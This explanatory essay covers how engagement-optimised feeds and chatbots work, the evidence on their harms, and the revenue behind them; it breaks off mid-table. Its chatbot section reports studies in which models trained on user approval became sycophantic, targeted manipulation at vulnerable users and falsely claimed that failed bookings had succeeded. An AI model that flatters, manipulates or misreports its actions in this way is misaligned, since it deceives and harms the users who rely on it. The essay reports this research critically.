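# Why companies keep harmful engagement-optimised systems running, and what it takes to withdraw them

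## What engagement-optimised systems are and what withdrawing one means

Engagement is the measured use of an online service: time spent, clicks, likes, messages sent, and the number of days a person comes back. An engagement-optimised system is software whose owner selects or trains its outputs to raise those measures. Ranked social media feeds, such as TikTok's "For You" page and Instagram's Explore tab, are familiar examples. Some chatbots are also engagement-optimised, because their makers tuned them on users' reactions or chose between versions by how often people returned.

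Social networks made this kind of ranking central to their products during the 2010s, and regulators have since begun to challenge it. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* (November 2026), the European Commission challenges the feed under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their design creates. Withdrawing an engagement-optimised system means taking the system, or the objective that causes the harm, out of use for some or all of its users.

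*Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Arvind Narayanan, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) explains why companies chose to optimise for engagement. They may want advertising revenue, contented users or a healthier public debate, but those aims don't help a program decide which post to show one person at one moment. The program relies instead on reactions such as likes and skipped videos, which arrive within seconds and for every post. The companies' engineers know that engagement is a stand-in for what the companies want.

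### How a feed ranks posts

A feed starts from far more posts than anyone could read. On Instagram's Explore tab, a retrieval step collects a few thousand candidates from billions of posts (Meta, 2023). Some resemble things the user liked before, and others are popular nearby. A light model narrows these down, and a heavier one scores the best hundred. A Knight First Amendment Institute comparison of five platforms found the same basic sequence on all of them.

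For each surviving post, the heavier model estimates the probability that this particular user will click, like, ask to see less, and so on. The estimates come from past behaviour. Narayanan boils the method down to one question: how did similar users react to similar posts? X (2026), in the notes to its published ranking code, lists fifteen predicted actions, among them liking, replying, pausing on a post, blocking its author and reporting it. The system then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

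score = Σ (weight × predicted probability of the action)

The sign Σ means "add up over all the actions". Actions that signal dislike, such as blocking, have negative weights, so they lower the score. The system ranks the posts from highest score to lowest, with some adjustments, such as filtering out harmful material or not showing the same author twice in a row. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022) describes a weighted sum of this kind as the main part of the formula on most platforms. The formula is the feed's ranking objective. People choose its weights, and a model supplies the probabilities.

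A small example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose a user might see either a friend's holiday photograph or a post calling the town's new cycle lane a disgrace. Of every 1,000 similar users, 20 would like the photograph and 1 would comment on it, while 5 would like the cycle-lane post and 3 would comment on it. A like has a weight of 1.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment weighs 5 | Score if a comment weighs 30 |
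|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photograph | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| Cycle-lane post | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.020 | 0.095 |

With a comment weight of 5, the photograph ranks first. The order flips at 7.5, and at 30 the cycle-lane post scores almost twice as high as the photograph. The posts and the user are the same throughout, and nobody wrote a rule in favour of arguments.

The probabilities here are invented, but the larger weight is based on a real system. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported from internal documents that Facebook's 2018 overhaul of its News Feed gave a like one point, an emoji reaction five and a significant comment thirty, with further multipliers for how close the two users were. Facebook said it wanted to increase contact between friends and family. Its data scientists later wrote of "unhealthy side effects"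 in politics and news.

Twitter, as X was then called, published its ranking weights in 2023. A reply counted for 27 retweets and a like for half of one, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. Narayanan pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* that Twitter kept these numbers separate from the program code because it adjusted them so often. He was also glad that the algorithm did not predict whether a user would pause on a post, since people linger over things they would never endorse. X's 2026 list includes that prediction. The newer code appears to omit the weights, as the Leibniz Institute for Media Research noted in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*.

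A company can therefore change what a feed optimises by editing a few numbers. Facebook did this in 2020, when it cut the weight on reshares from 30 to 1.5. Predicting the effects is much harder. Narayanan suspects that the cut helped posts that bait people into commenting, because the weight on comments stayed high.

### How a chatbot comes to be optimised for engagement

A feed ranks existing posts, but a chatbot writes its own replies, so one way to optimise it for engagement is to rank several drafts of each reply. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a clear example from Chai Research, which runs an app of chatbot friends, mentors and fictional characters. The researchers took 50 million partial conversations from the app and labelled the chatbot's replies by what the user did next. In the simplest version,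 a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back at all. They then trained a second, smaller model to predict that label. When a user sent a message, the chatbot drafted several replies (four in the early experiments), the second model scored them, and the user saw the one with the highest score. The average length of conversations grew by up to 70%, and the share of users who kept coming back rose by more than 30%.

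Other developers use such predictions in training. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of character chatbots in live use, describes models that predict whether a user will continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. The developers used these predictions to choose which replies to train the chatbot on further.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains a model by rating its responses against a set of reward signals and adjusting the model towards the higher-rated ones. The relative weights of the signals shape the result, much as the weights do in a feed. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the default ChatGPT model, added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been holding back sycophancy, a chatbot's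 tendency to flatter and agree with users instead of telling them what is true or good for them.

How a company can undo the optimisation depends on where it is in the system. Chai's scoring model is separate from the chatbot, so an engineer can disconnect it. If training has made the chatbot itself more likely to give pleasing replies, there is no single number to edit. The company has to retrain the model, add instructions to counteract the tendency, or go back to an older version.

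A company can also optimise for engagement without training on it, by selecting among versions of a model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI. Engineers made many candidate versions of that month's update and tested a handful on live users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of the standout version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off, but OpenAI released it. If flattering versions bring people back, and the company keeps whichever version brings people back, it will end up with a flattering model even if nobody intends it.

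In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI denies that it is after people's attention. It says that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users did what they came for, and that it tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly because returning shows that the product is useful. Return visits can be a sign of usefulness, but dependence, meaning reliance that makes it hard to stop, also produces them, and the count alone cannot distinguish the two.

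These systems also include features around the model. Many companion chatbots let users choose a background, persona, avatar and voice. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) cites research linking such design to emotional attachment, as well as work on companions that act disappointed when the user leaves. Remembered details can also make a companion feel irreplaceable, so users may experience a change of model as the loss of a relationship, according to *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers' overreliance on such chatbots. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

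### Metrics and tests

Daily, weekly and monthly active users are the numbers of people who use a service at least once in a day, week or month. Retention is the share of new users who are still using it some time later. Irvine and colleagues, for example, measured the share who chatted on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. Other measures are session length and total time spent. Retention takes weeks to measure, so engineers look for quicker measures that correlate with it. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that the number of "successful sessions" at Pinterest correlated with weekly active users and with the number of days on which people had used the service in the past fortnight.

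In an A/B test, a company gives a changed version to randomly chosen users and compares them with the rest. In a retention test, for example, Chai split new users into two groups of at least 10,000 and followed them for thirty days. A holdout group consists of users whom a company keeps on the old version after releasing a change to everyone else, so that it can measure the lasting effect. Measuring for longer can reverse a short-term result. Narayanan cites a long-running test at Facebook in which more notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year.

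A guardrail metric is a measure, such as daily users or revenue, that a change may not worsen beyond a set limit. Meta's account of Explore describes the practice without using the name. Engineers pick a goal metric, set "regressions thresholds" for some others, and let software search for the settings that do best within those limits. The choice of goal and guardrail affects which changes the company accepts. If time spent is the goal and user complaints are the guardrail, the company accepts changes that increase time spent unless complaints rise too far. If the two are reversed, it rejects a change that cuts complaints when the change also reduces time spent too much.

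Narayanan observes that no such comparison can detect harms that also reach the comparison group. If a feed damages a country's politics, for example, it affects users in both groups.

### Degrees of withdrawal

The mildest form of withdrawal is to change the system's objective while keeping the product running. In 2012, YouTube stopped ranking videos by the likelihood of a click, which had filled the site with lurid thumbnails, and started ranking them by expected watch time. Watch time is also a measure of engagement, so a new objective can still be harmful. The change can also cover only some of the content. In spring 2020, Facebook reduced the boost it gave to civic and health posts that were likely to draw comments and reshares as they spread from user to user.

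A company can go further and remove a feature, such as autoplay on a video feed or memory in a chatbot. It can exclude a group of users, most obviously children. It can also retire a model or close the service. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported the plan shortly beforehand.

Any of these can be less complete than it sounds. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed its older models from ChatGPT, but developers could still pay to use them through its programming interface, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is editing its GPT-5 rollout on the fly*. The removal of HH was partial in another way, because OpenAI went back to its March version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries count that version among the updates that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had called too sycophantic.

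EU law uses the word "withdrawal" more narrowly, to mean stopping further supply. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, defines an AI system broadly enough to include software that generates recommendations, so the definition covers feeds as well as chatbots. The European Commission's *Article 3* text defines "withdrawal" as any measure "aiming to prevent an AI system in the supply chain" from "being made available on the market". It uses "recall" for systems already in use, meaning any measure that aims at "the return to the provider or taking out of service", or at "disabling the use", of a system "made available to deployers". The version of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 3* that includes the 2026 amendments has the same definitions.

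Closing a service fits the definitions of both withdrawal and recall, and retiring a model roughly does. The difficulty is that recall concerns deployers, which the Act defines as people or organisations using a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A firm that builds GPT-4o into its product is therefore a deployer, unlike someone who chats with it at home. Read literally, the definition of recall leaves out the home users OpenAI cut off in August 2025 and covers the business customers whose access it left in place. A social network running its own feed also fits awkwardly, because it is probably both provider and deployer. Excluding children would be a partial withdrawal or recall at most, because the definitions do not mention groups of users. Changing the objective or removing a feature fits neither definition, because the system stays on the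 market and in service.

A company can technically carry out all five steps. OpenAI decided on a Sunday to drop HH, changed the model's instructions that night, and began a full return to the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Feed engineers routinely adjust ranking weights. Stopping the current feed is not hard, although building a better one may be. The remaining question is why a company keeps such a system running after its own staff have warned it of the harm.

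## How optimising for engagement amplifies harm

People often do things online that they would rather not do, such as reading to the bottom of an argument that annoys them or watching one more video at midnight. A ranking system responds to a comment or extra minutes of viewing by showing similar posts to more people, whose reactions push those posts higher still.

Critics say engagement-optimised systems show people more hostile or false material, keep them online longer than they would like, and damage their mental health. Each of these claims could be true without the others. There is good evidence that ranking for engagement shows people more hostile material. There is less evidence on compulsive use, and one careful experiment on mental health found the opposite of what most people would expect.

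### A model with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who finishes a bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

Their model applies this to someone scrolling through a feed, who has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If a post appeals to the impulsive self, the person goes on to the next post without considering whether to leave. The reflective self decides whether to stay only when a post doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. But it also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it does so knowing how the impulsive self behaves. Kleinberg and his co-authors count only the reflective self's benefit as the user's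 welfare.

The model uses four quantities: v, the average value of a post to the reflective self; W, what the person could have gained by doing something else; q, the chance after each post that the reflective self wants to go on; and p, the chance that a post hooks the impulsive self. The paper calls p "moreishness".

A visit then has two stretches. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) posts on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the person remains only because the impulsive self keeps biting, for another p/(1 − p) posts on average, and loses W on each. Adding the two stretches together gives:

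session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If welfare would be negative, the reflective self stays away and both numbers are zero. Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.9, so the reflective self wants ten posts and gains half a point from each. The table shows what happens as the posts become more moreish and nothing else changes.

| Chance that a post hooks the impulsive self (p) | Average posts per visit | Welfare per visit |
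|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 11 | 4 |
| 3/4 | 13 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| 9/10 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A company that tracks session length sees steady progress from 10 posts to 15, and then the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever posts differ only in moreishness, the setting that maximises session length leaves the user with no benefit. Suppose the company had instead found posts with no hook that interest the reflective self for longer, so that it wants 15 of them. The session is again 15 posts long, but welfare is 7.5. An A/B test that measured only session length could not tell these two feeds apart, even if the company cared only about its users' happiness.

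The model allows for some engagement to be good, since moreish posts may also be better posts. In that case, engagement and welfare rise together for a while before diverging. The model doesn't explain lasting damage, where people end up worse off than if they had never joined. The reflective self foresees how the visit will go, so the worst it can expect is to gain nothing. Lasting damage would require another problem, such as people misjudging how long they will stay or feeling unable to leave because their friends are there. The model also leaves out how past use can change later cravings, which formal models of addiction include.

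### What Twitter's ranking added

An angry feed is weak evidence about an algorithm, because the user may follow angry people. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) separated the algorithm's effect from the user's choice of accounts. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers retrieved the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and rated the emotions in each tweet, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

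The differences here are in standard deviations, which measure how widely ratings varied within the chronological feed. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Tweets that the algorithm picked expressed more anger (0.47), were more partisan (0.24) and showed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24). Among political tweets alone, the gap in anger was 0.75. Readers also felt somewhat worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's choices (0.17).

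Participants rated the algorithm's selection very slightly higher overall than the chronological one (0.06), but they rated its political tweets lower (0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. The two-selves model would predict roughly this difference between behaviour and stated preference, although the stated preference isn't always the truer one. Some people may tell a researcher that they dislike quarrels because it sounds better.

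The preferences people state on reflection are biased too. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's Twitter feed by what that person said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, mostly because the new ranking dropped tweets by political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level.

The audit is strong evidence that this algorithm amplified hostile content beyond what people chose by following accounts. It is not evidence of compulsive use, and it recorded how people felt about individual tweets at one moment. Milli and her co-authors point out that experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of ranking on political polarisation over up to three months. The audit's participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

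Other platforms show a similar pattern. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a study on Bluesky in which a chronological feed exposed people to less contentious content than an engagement-based one. In an experiment with 8 million users of a TikTok-like app in India, Kalra (2025) replaced the ranking with random posts, which cut exposure to toxic content by 27% and use of the app by 35%. But people with the random feed shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts, so demand for those posts didn't come only from the ranking.

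### Does hostility keep people online?

These comparisons change everything about a feed at once, so they can't show whether the hostile posts are what hold people's attention. To test that, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, removed hostile text without changing the ranking. They recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, to install a browser extension on their computers. The extension recorded normal use for two weeks, then hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group for six weeks, without telling them. Text counted as toxic if software predicted that at least three in ten human raters would find it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion.

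The extension hid 7% of the posts, comments and replies that would have appeared. Overall engagement fell only slightly, by 0.054 standard deviations. The effect was larger on Facebook, where people spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day (9%) and saw 27% fewer advertisements. They also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on a list of 38 other sites, especially other social media, so some of their browsing moved elsewhere. Their own posts and comments became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, even though the extension did not alter what they wrote.

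A follow-up survey of 4,120 people helps explain why. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to click through to the comments, apparently out of curiosity. The researchers also asked how much people would want to be paid to read similar posts again. They found some evidence that people wanted more for hateful posts than for neutral ones, but profanity made no difference. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues revised their abstract in May 2026, keeping the finding about curiosity but no longer mentioning welfare. The experiment supports the claim that hostile content raises engagement, but provides only weak evidence that people regret the result.

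Hiding toxic posts worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression in a six-week experiment with 664 people on Facebook, X and Reddit. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports that symptoms increased by 0.15 standard deviations on standard clinical questionnaires, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. If toxic posts hold people against their better judgement, we would expect hiding them to make people feel better. Hiding the same proportion of non-toxic posts at random had no such effect, so annoyance at gaps in the feed doesn't fully explain the result.

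Loneliness also rose, by 0.34 standard deviations, and the researchers think the harm came mainly through this increase. A rude post may come from a cousin or an old colleague, and hiding it also hides what that person is upset about. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, and close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, which is organised around topics.

This is a serious problem for the simplest account, in which the feed makes people ill by showing them nasty posts. The feed could still harm people in other ways, such as through lost sleep or unflattering comparisons with others, and experiments in which people stop using Facebook altogether have found small improvements in wellbeing. The extension only deleted items from the existing feed, so the result also doesn't show how people would feel with a feed built on a different objective.

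### Facebook's 2018 change and the people who write the posts

An experiment that lasts a few weeks and involves a few hundred readers does not change what gets posted. Over months, however, publishers and politicians notice which kinds of posts a feed promotes and produce more of them. Facebook's 2018 overhaul of its News Feed is the best-documented case.

Facebook called its new goal "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said people would benefit from talking to friends more and watching video less. Hagey and Horwitz found a second motive in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had all declined during 2017, and staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook. The new formula weighted comments and reshares far more heavily than likes. One component, "downstream MSI", also counted the reactions expected further along a chain of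 reshares.

According to CNN Business, Facebook built the first version in just over a month. Someone asked in an internal note how rigorous research could be used to set the weights in that time. A spokeswoman said that the change was not a "sea change", that it was based on considerable research, and that Facebook had tested several versions before launch.

By Facebook's own measures, the change worked. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. People found posts from close friends more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But in surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

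Jonah Peretti, who ran the publisher BuzzFeed, also complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. One of their successful posts, about things that white people are "guilty of saying", drew 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. Facebook researchers reported in 2019 that a Polish party's social media team had moved from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and that the team blamed the algorithm. Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Other Facebook staff found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

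Some of this evidence is weak. BuzzFeed and the parties had an interest in their own reach, and nobody could know what would have happened in Poland under the old formula. A Facebook spokesman said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. The firmest evidence for amplification comes from a test in which less false content spread after Facebook reduced the downstream component for posts on civic and health matters. The ranking change offers little support for a claim about compulsive use, since people spent less time on Facebook afterwards.

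### Chatbots that learn from approval

Because a chatbot writes its own replies, training it on users' reactions can produce behaviour that nobody wrote or chose.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues started with a small Llama model that Meta had already trained to be safe. A second language model played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot towards the replies that had pleased these simulated users. In conversations resembling therapy, some of the users wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal, and the chatbot learned to give it within a few rounds. In another setting, the chatbot had to book a flight with a tool that failed without the user seeing, and it learned to report that the booking had gone through.

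Most real people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. The researchers therefore ran the therapy setting again with only 2% of users rewarding harmful encouragement, and described those users in ways that suggested they were gullible or dependent. The chatbot learned to give harmful encouragement to that 2% and sensible advice to everyone else. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, it scored about the same as before the training.

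The obvious remedies worked badly. In the therapy setting, adding safety examples changed little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot began talking people out of booking instead.

The experiments involved no real people, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of their scenarios are unrealistic. The results show that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does. The closest real case is the April 2025 GPT-4o update, in which OpenAI made several changes, including adding a new signal from users' ratings.

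The evidence from real people is better for milder flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advice-givers did. In one of their three experiments, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot set up either to take their side or to disapprove. Those who got support were about one point surer, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated themselves 13% more likely to come back. In a separate experiment, people trusted advice less when they believed it came from an AI, but it swayed them just as much.

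This is evidence of harm to people's judgement and of a commercial reason to leave that harm in place. It is weaker evidence of dependence, despite the paper's title, because people had a single exchange with the chatbot and only said they intended to return. Cheng and colleagues also used a critical chatbot for comparison rather than a neutral one, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so some of the gap may reflect the effect of criticism.

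Chatbots can become sycophantic before developers train them on people's approval. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. Developers first train a model on large amounts of text, then on examples of good answers, and only then on people's preferences between answers. Before that last stage, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

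*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites contrary evidence from an earlier analysis of preference data from Anthropic, in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Both findings may be right if raters reward agreement but the model already agrees with nearly everything. The study by Yang and colleagues didn't cover training on live users' ratings or choosing between versions by how often people return, but it does suggest that a company could remove every approval signal and still have a flattering chatbot.

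The best evidence on attachment comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal workings of a Llama model to make it warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday. People found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale in the first session, but by 4 points in the twentieth.

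Attachment, by contrast, increased. People felt sadder when conversations with the warm versions ended, and this sadness grew over the month, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. They also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, although the four weeks had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health. The researchers fixed how often people talked to the chatbot, so the trial could not measure compulsive use directly. But participants wanted the chatbot more while enjoying it less, a common early sign of dependence. Developers usually train on ratings of short, isolated conversations, and Kirk and colleagues conclude that such ratings overstate how much people will like a warm chatbot after a month.

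## How engagement becomes revenue and why companies compete for it

An advertising company earns money when a user sees an advert, so longer and more frequent visits give it more to sell. A user's anger or attachment can raise revenue only indirectly, by leading to such visits.

### The arithmetic of an advertising feed

A feed's advertising revenue is the product of four numbers:

revenue = users × time per user × adverts per unit of time × price per advert

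Suppose a million people each spend 30 minutes a day on a feed that shows an advert every two minutes, and the company running it charges advertisers $10 per thousand showings. The company shows 15 million adverts and earns $150,000 a day. If everyone stays one minute longer each day, it earns another $5,000 a day.

The first three numbers multiply to give the total showings, or impressions. Meta publishes the growth of impressions and of the average price, so anyone can check the formula against its accounts. EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) reports that impressions rose by 10% and the price by 14% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Together, these increases give revenue growth of about 25%. Meta's advertising revenue rose by 26%, to $63.06 billion, and rounding explains the difference.

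Little of this growth comes from new users. In its second-quarter results, Meta (2026) reported advertising revenue of $59.36 billion, with 3% more daily users than a year before but 14% more impressions, so each daily user saw about 11% more adverts. People may have stayed longer, or Meta may have shown more adverts per minute; the company doesn't publish how much each contributed. *Meta adds users and revenue as AI costs climb* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that Meta's apps had 3.64 billion daily users by the third quarter. With that many people already using the apps, most further growth has to come from more time spent on them, more adverts per minute or higher advert prices.

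If people spent 1% less time on Meta's apps, and the number of users, adverts per minute and advert prices stayed the same, Meta would lose 1% of $63.06 billion in quarterly revenue. That is about $631 million a quarter, or roughly $2.5 billion a year. Most of the loss would come out of profit, because Meta's staff and data centres would cost nearly the same. Operating profit for the quarter was $12.99 billion after a $9.89 billion charge for a legal agreement over teenagers' mental health. The lost $631 million would be just under 3% of operating profit before that charge.

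Each assumption could be wrong. Advert prices may rise when there are fewer adverts for sale, and a rise of half a per cent would shrink the loss to about $320 million. Meta could also avoid any loss at first by showing slightly more adverts per minute. Finally, the estimate gives every minute the same value, although advertisers pay far more to reach an American than an Indian.

The loss could also be larger than the formula implies. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic text, people spent 9% less time on Facebook but saw 27% fewer adverts. 1% of users' time is almost certainly worth hundreds of millions of dollars a quarter to Meta, but a more precise figure would need data that only Meta has.

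### What young users are worth

Companies don't publish their revenue by age, so Raffoul, Ward and colleagues (2023) estimated it with a simulation in *Social media platforms generate billions of dollars in revenue from U.S. youth*. They combined surveys of how many people of each age use a platform with estimates of their daily minutes, then divided each platform's projected American advertising revenue among age groups in proportion to the time each group spent there. They estimated that six platforms earned nearly $11 billion from users under 18 in 2022, including more than $2 billion from children aged 12 or younger.

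| Platform | Share of US advertising revenue from under-18s, 2022 |
|---|---|
| Snapchat | 41% |
| TikTok | 35% |
| YouTube | 27% |
| Instagram | 16% |
| Twitter | 2% |
| Facebook | 1.9% |

The weak point of these estimates is the assumption that a minute of use earns the same at every age, which Raffoul and her co-authors made because they had no data on how it varies. Advertisers may pay less to reach a nine-year-old, who has no bank card, and US privacy law restricts personalised advertising aimed at children under 13. For both reasons, the estimates for young children on YouTube are probably too high. The published ranges reflect uncertainty in the surveys and the fitted model, so they don't account for this problem.

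A young user may also be valuable for the profit they will bring in later. Lifetime value is the total profit a company expects from a user before the user leaves. In the simplest version, if each user brings in a profit of m a year and a fraction s of users leave each year, the lifetime value is m/s. At $30 a year with 10% leaving, it is $300. If 5% leave, it doubles to $600.

Meta has estimated how much teenage users are worth to it. The complaint that 33 US states filed against Meta in 2023 quotes a 2018 internal email putting the lifetime value of a 13-year-old at "roughly $270 per teen". The states allege that this shows why Meta pursued young users. Meta replied that the complaint relied on selective quotations and cherry-picked documents. Another internal document, from 2020, called children aged 10 to 12 "a valuable but untapped audience", as Wells and Horwitz reported in the Wall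 Street Journal in 2021, just after Facebook paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram.

The $270 figure is surprisingly low compared with the simulation by Raffoul and colleagues, which estimated that Instagram earned $4 billion from 12.7 million American teenagers in 2022, or about $314 each in a single year. Both figures could be right, because profit is smaller than revenue and Meta's advertising business grew a lot between 2018 and 2022. Still, the gap is a reason to suspect that the simulation's estimate is too high. Even if the true total were much lower, young users would still be important to Snapchat and TikTok, and much less important to Facebook.

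### How chatbots earn money

Most chatbot companies started with subscriptions, where a customer's lifetime value can be calculated from the monthly price and cancellation rate. If a subscription costs $20 a month and 5% of subscribers cancel each month, the company can expect $400 from each new subscriber. Cutting the cancellation rate to 4% raises that to $500, as much as a 25% price rise would.

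Long conversations are less attractive to chatbot companies than long visits are to companies that run feeds. Every reply takes computing power, so a subscriber who chats for six hours a day may cost more than they pay. The ideal subscriber returns often enough to renew without using too much computing power, and an attached user is less likely to cancel. This helps explain why OpenAI watched how many people returned each day or week, and why its claim not to care about time spent is plausible but not very reassuring.

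Growth also matters because some of these companies depend on investors to cover their losses. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, put OpenAI's operating loss at $13.5 billion in the latest quarter. Its annualised revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, drew on a Wall Street Journal report and wrote that this was roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's target. OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round and planned to list its shares in 2027. It was in no immediate danger, since a person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. But releasing a model that people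 returned to less often would be awkward while the company was trying to raise money.

Pressure to grow does not always push a company to flatter people. OpenAI says its annualised revenue from business customers doubled in the third quarter, and a business that buys a coding assistant wants working code. Forlini also reports that Anthropic has done especially well with businesses. The incentive to build a chatbot that people find hard to stop using is strongest where the person chatting is the customer, as with companion apps and the consumer version of ChatGPT.

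Advertising strengthens the incentive to increase engagement. Free users cost a company money, but adverts give it a chance to earn revenue from each extra conversation. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced on 31 August that ChatGPT's adverts had reached $1 billion in annualised revenue in under 200 days, with tens of thousands of advertisers. The adverts help pay for free access to ChatGPT, which has more than a billion weekly users in total. By early December, annualised advertising revenue was $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holiday season, according to remarks by OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, covered in EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). She spoke just after Cyber Monday, one of the year's busiest days for online shopping, so the higher figure may not last.

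Even $3 billion is only about 6% of OpenAI's annualised revenue. It comes to at most $3 a year per weekly user, against about $69 per daily user at Meta. The comparison overstates the gap somewhat, because a service has more weekly users than daily ones, but OpenAI clearly has plenty of room to sell more adverts. When it announced its advertising plans in January 2026, the company said that it did not optimise ChatGPT for time spent. There is no public evidence that it has since started, though it has a stronger commercial reason to do so than it had a year ago.

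Companies could also charge a commission on what people buy through a chatbot. Meta has named commerce fees and subscriptions as possible revenue sources for Muse, its personal agent, and Zuckerberg says shopping is Muse's most common use. A purchase that takes two minutes can earn the same commission as one that takes an hour, so fees would weaken the link between how long people use the chatbot and how much the company earns. They would also give the company a reason to steer people towards buying things.

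### A game with two companies

Rivals can make it more expensive for a company to adopt a gentler feed, even if the company knows the feed would be better for its users and is willing to give up some revenue.

Imagine two companies whose feeds each get 50 million hours of use a day. Each hour earns ten cents after ordinary costs. Either company can restrain its feed or push it as hard as possible. Pushing costs an extra $1 million a day in computing and payments to video-makers. If only one company pushes, it takes 20 million hours a day from the other. The table gives their daily profits.

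| | B restrains its feed | B pushes its feed |
|---|---|---|
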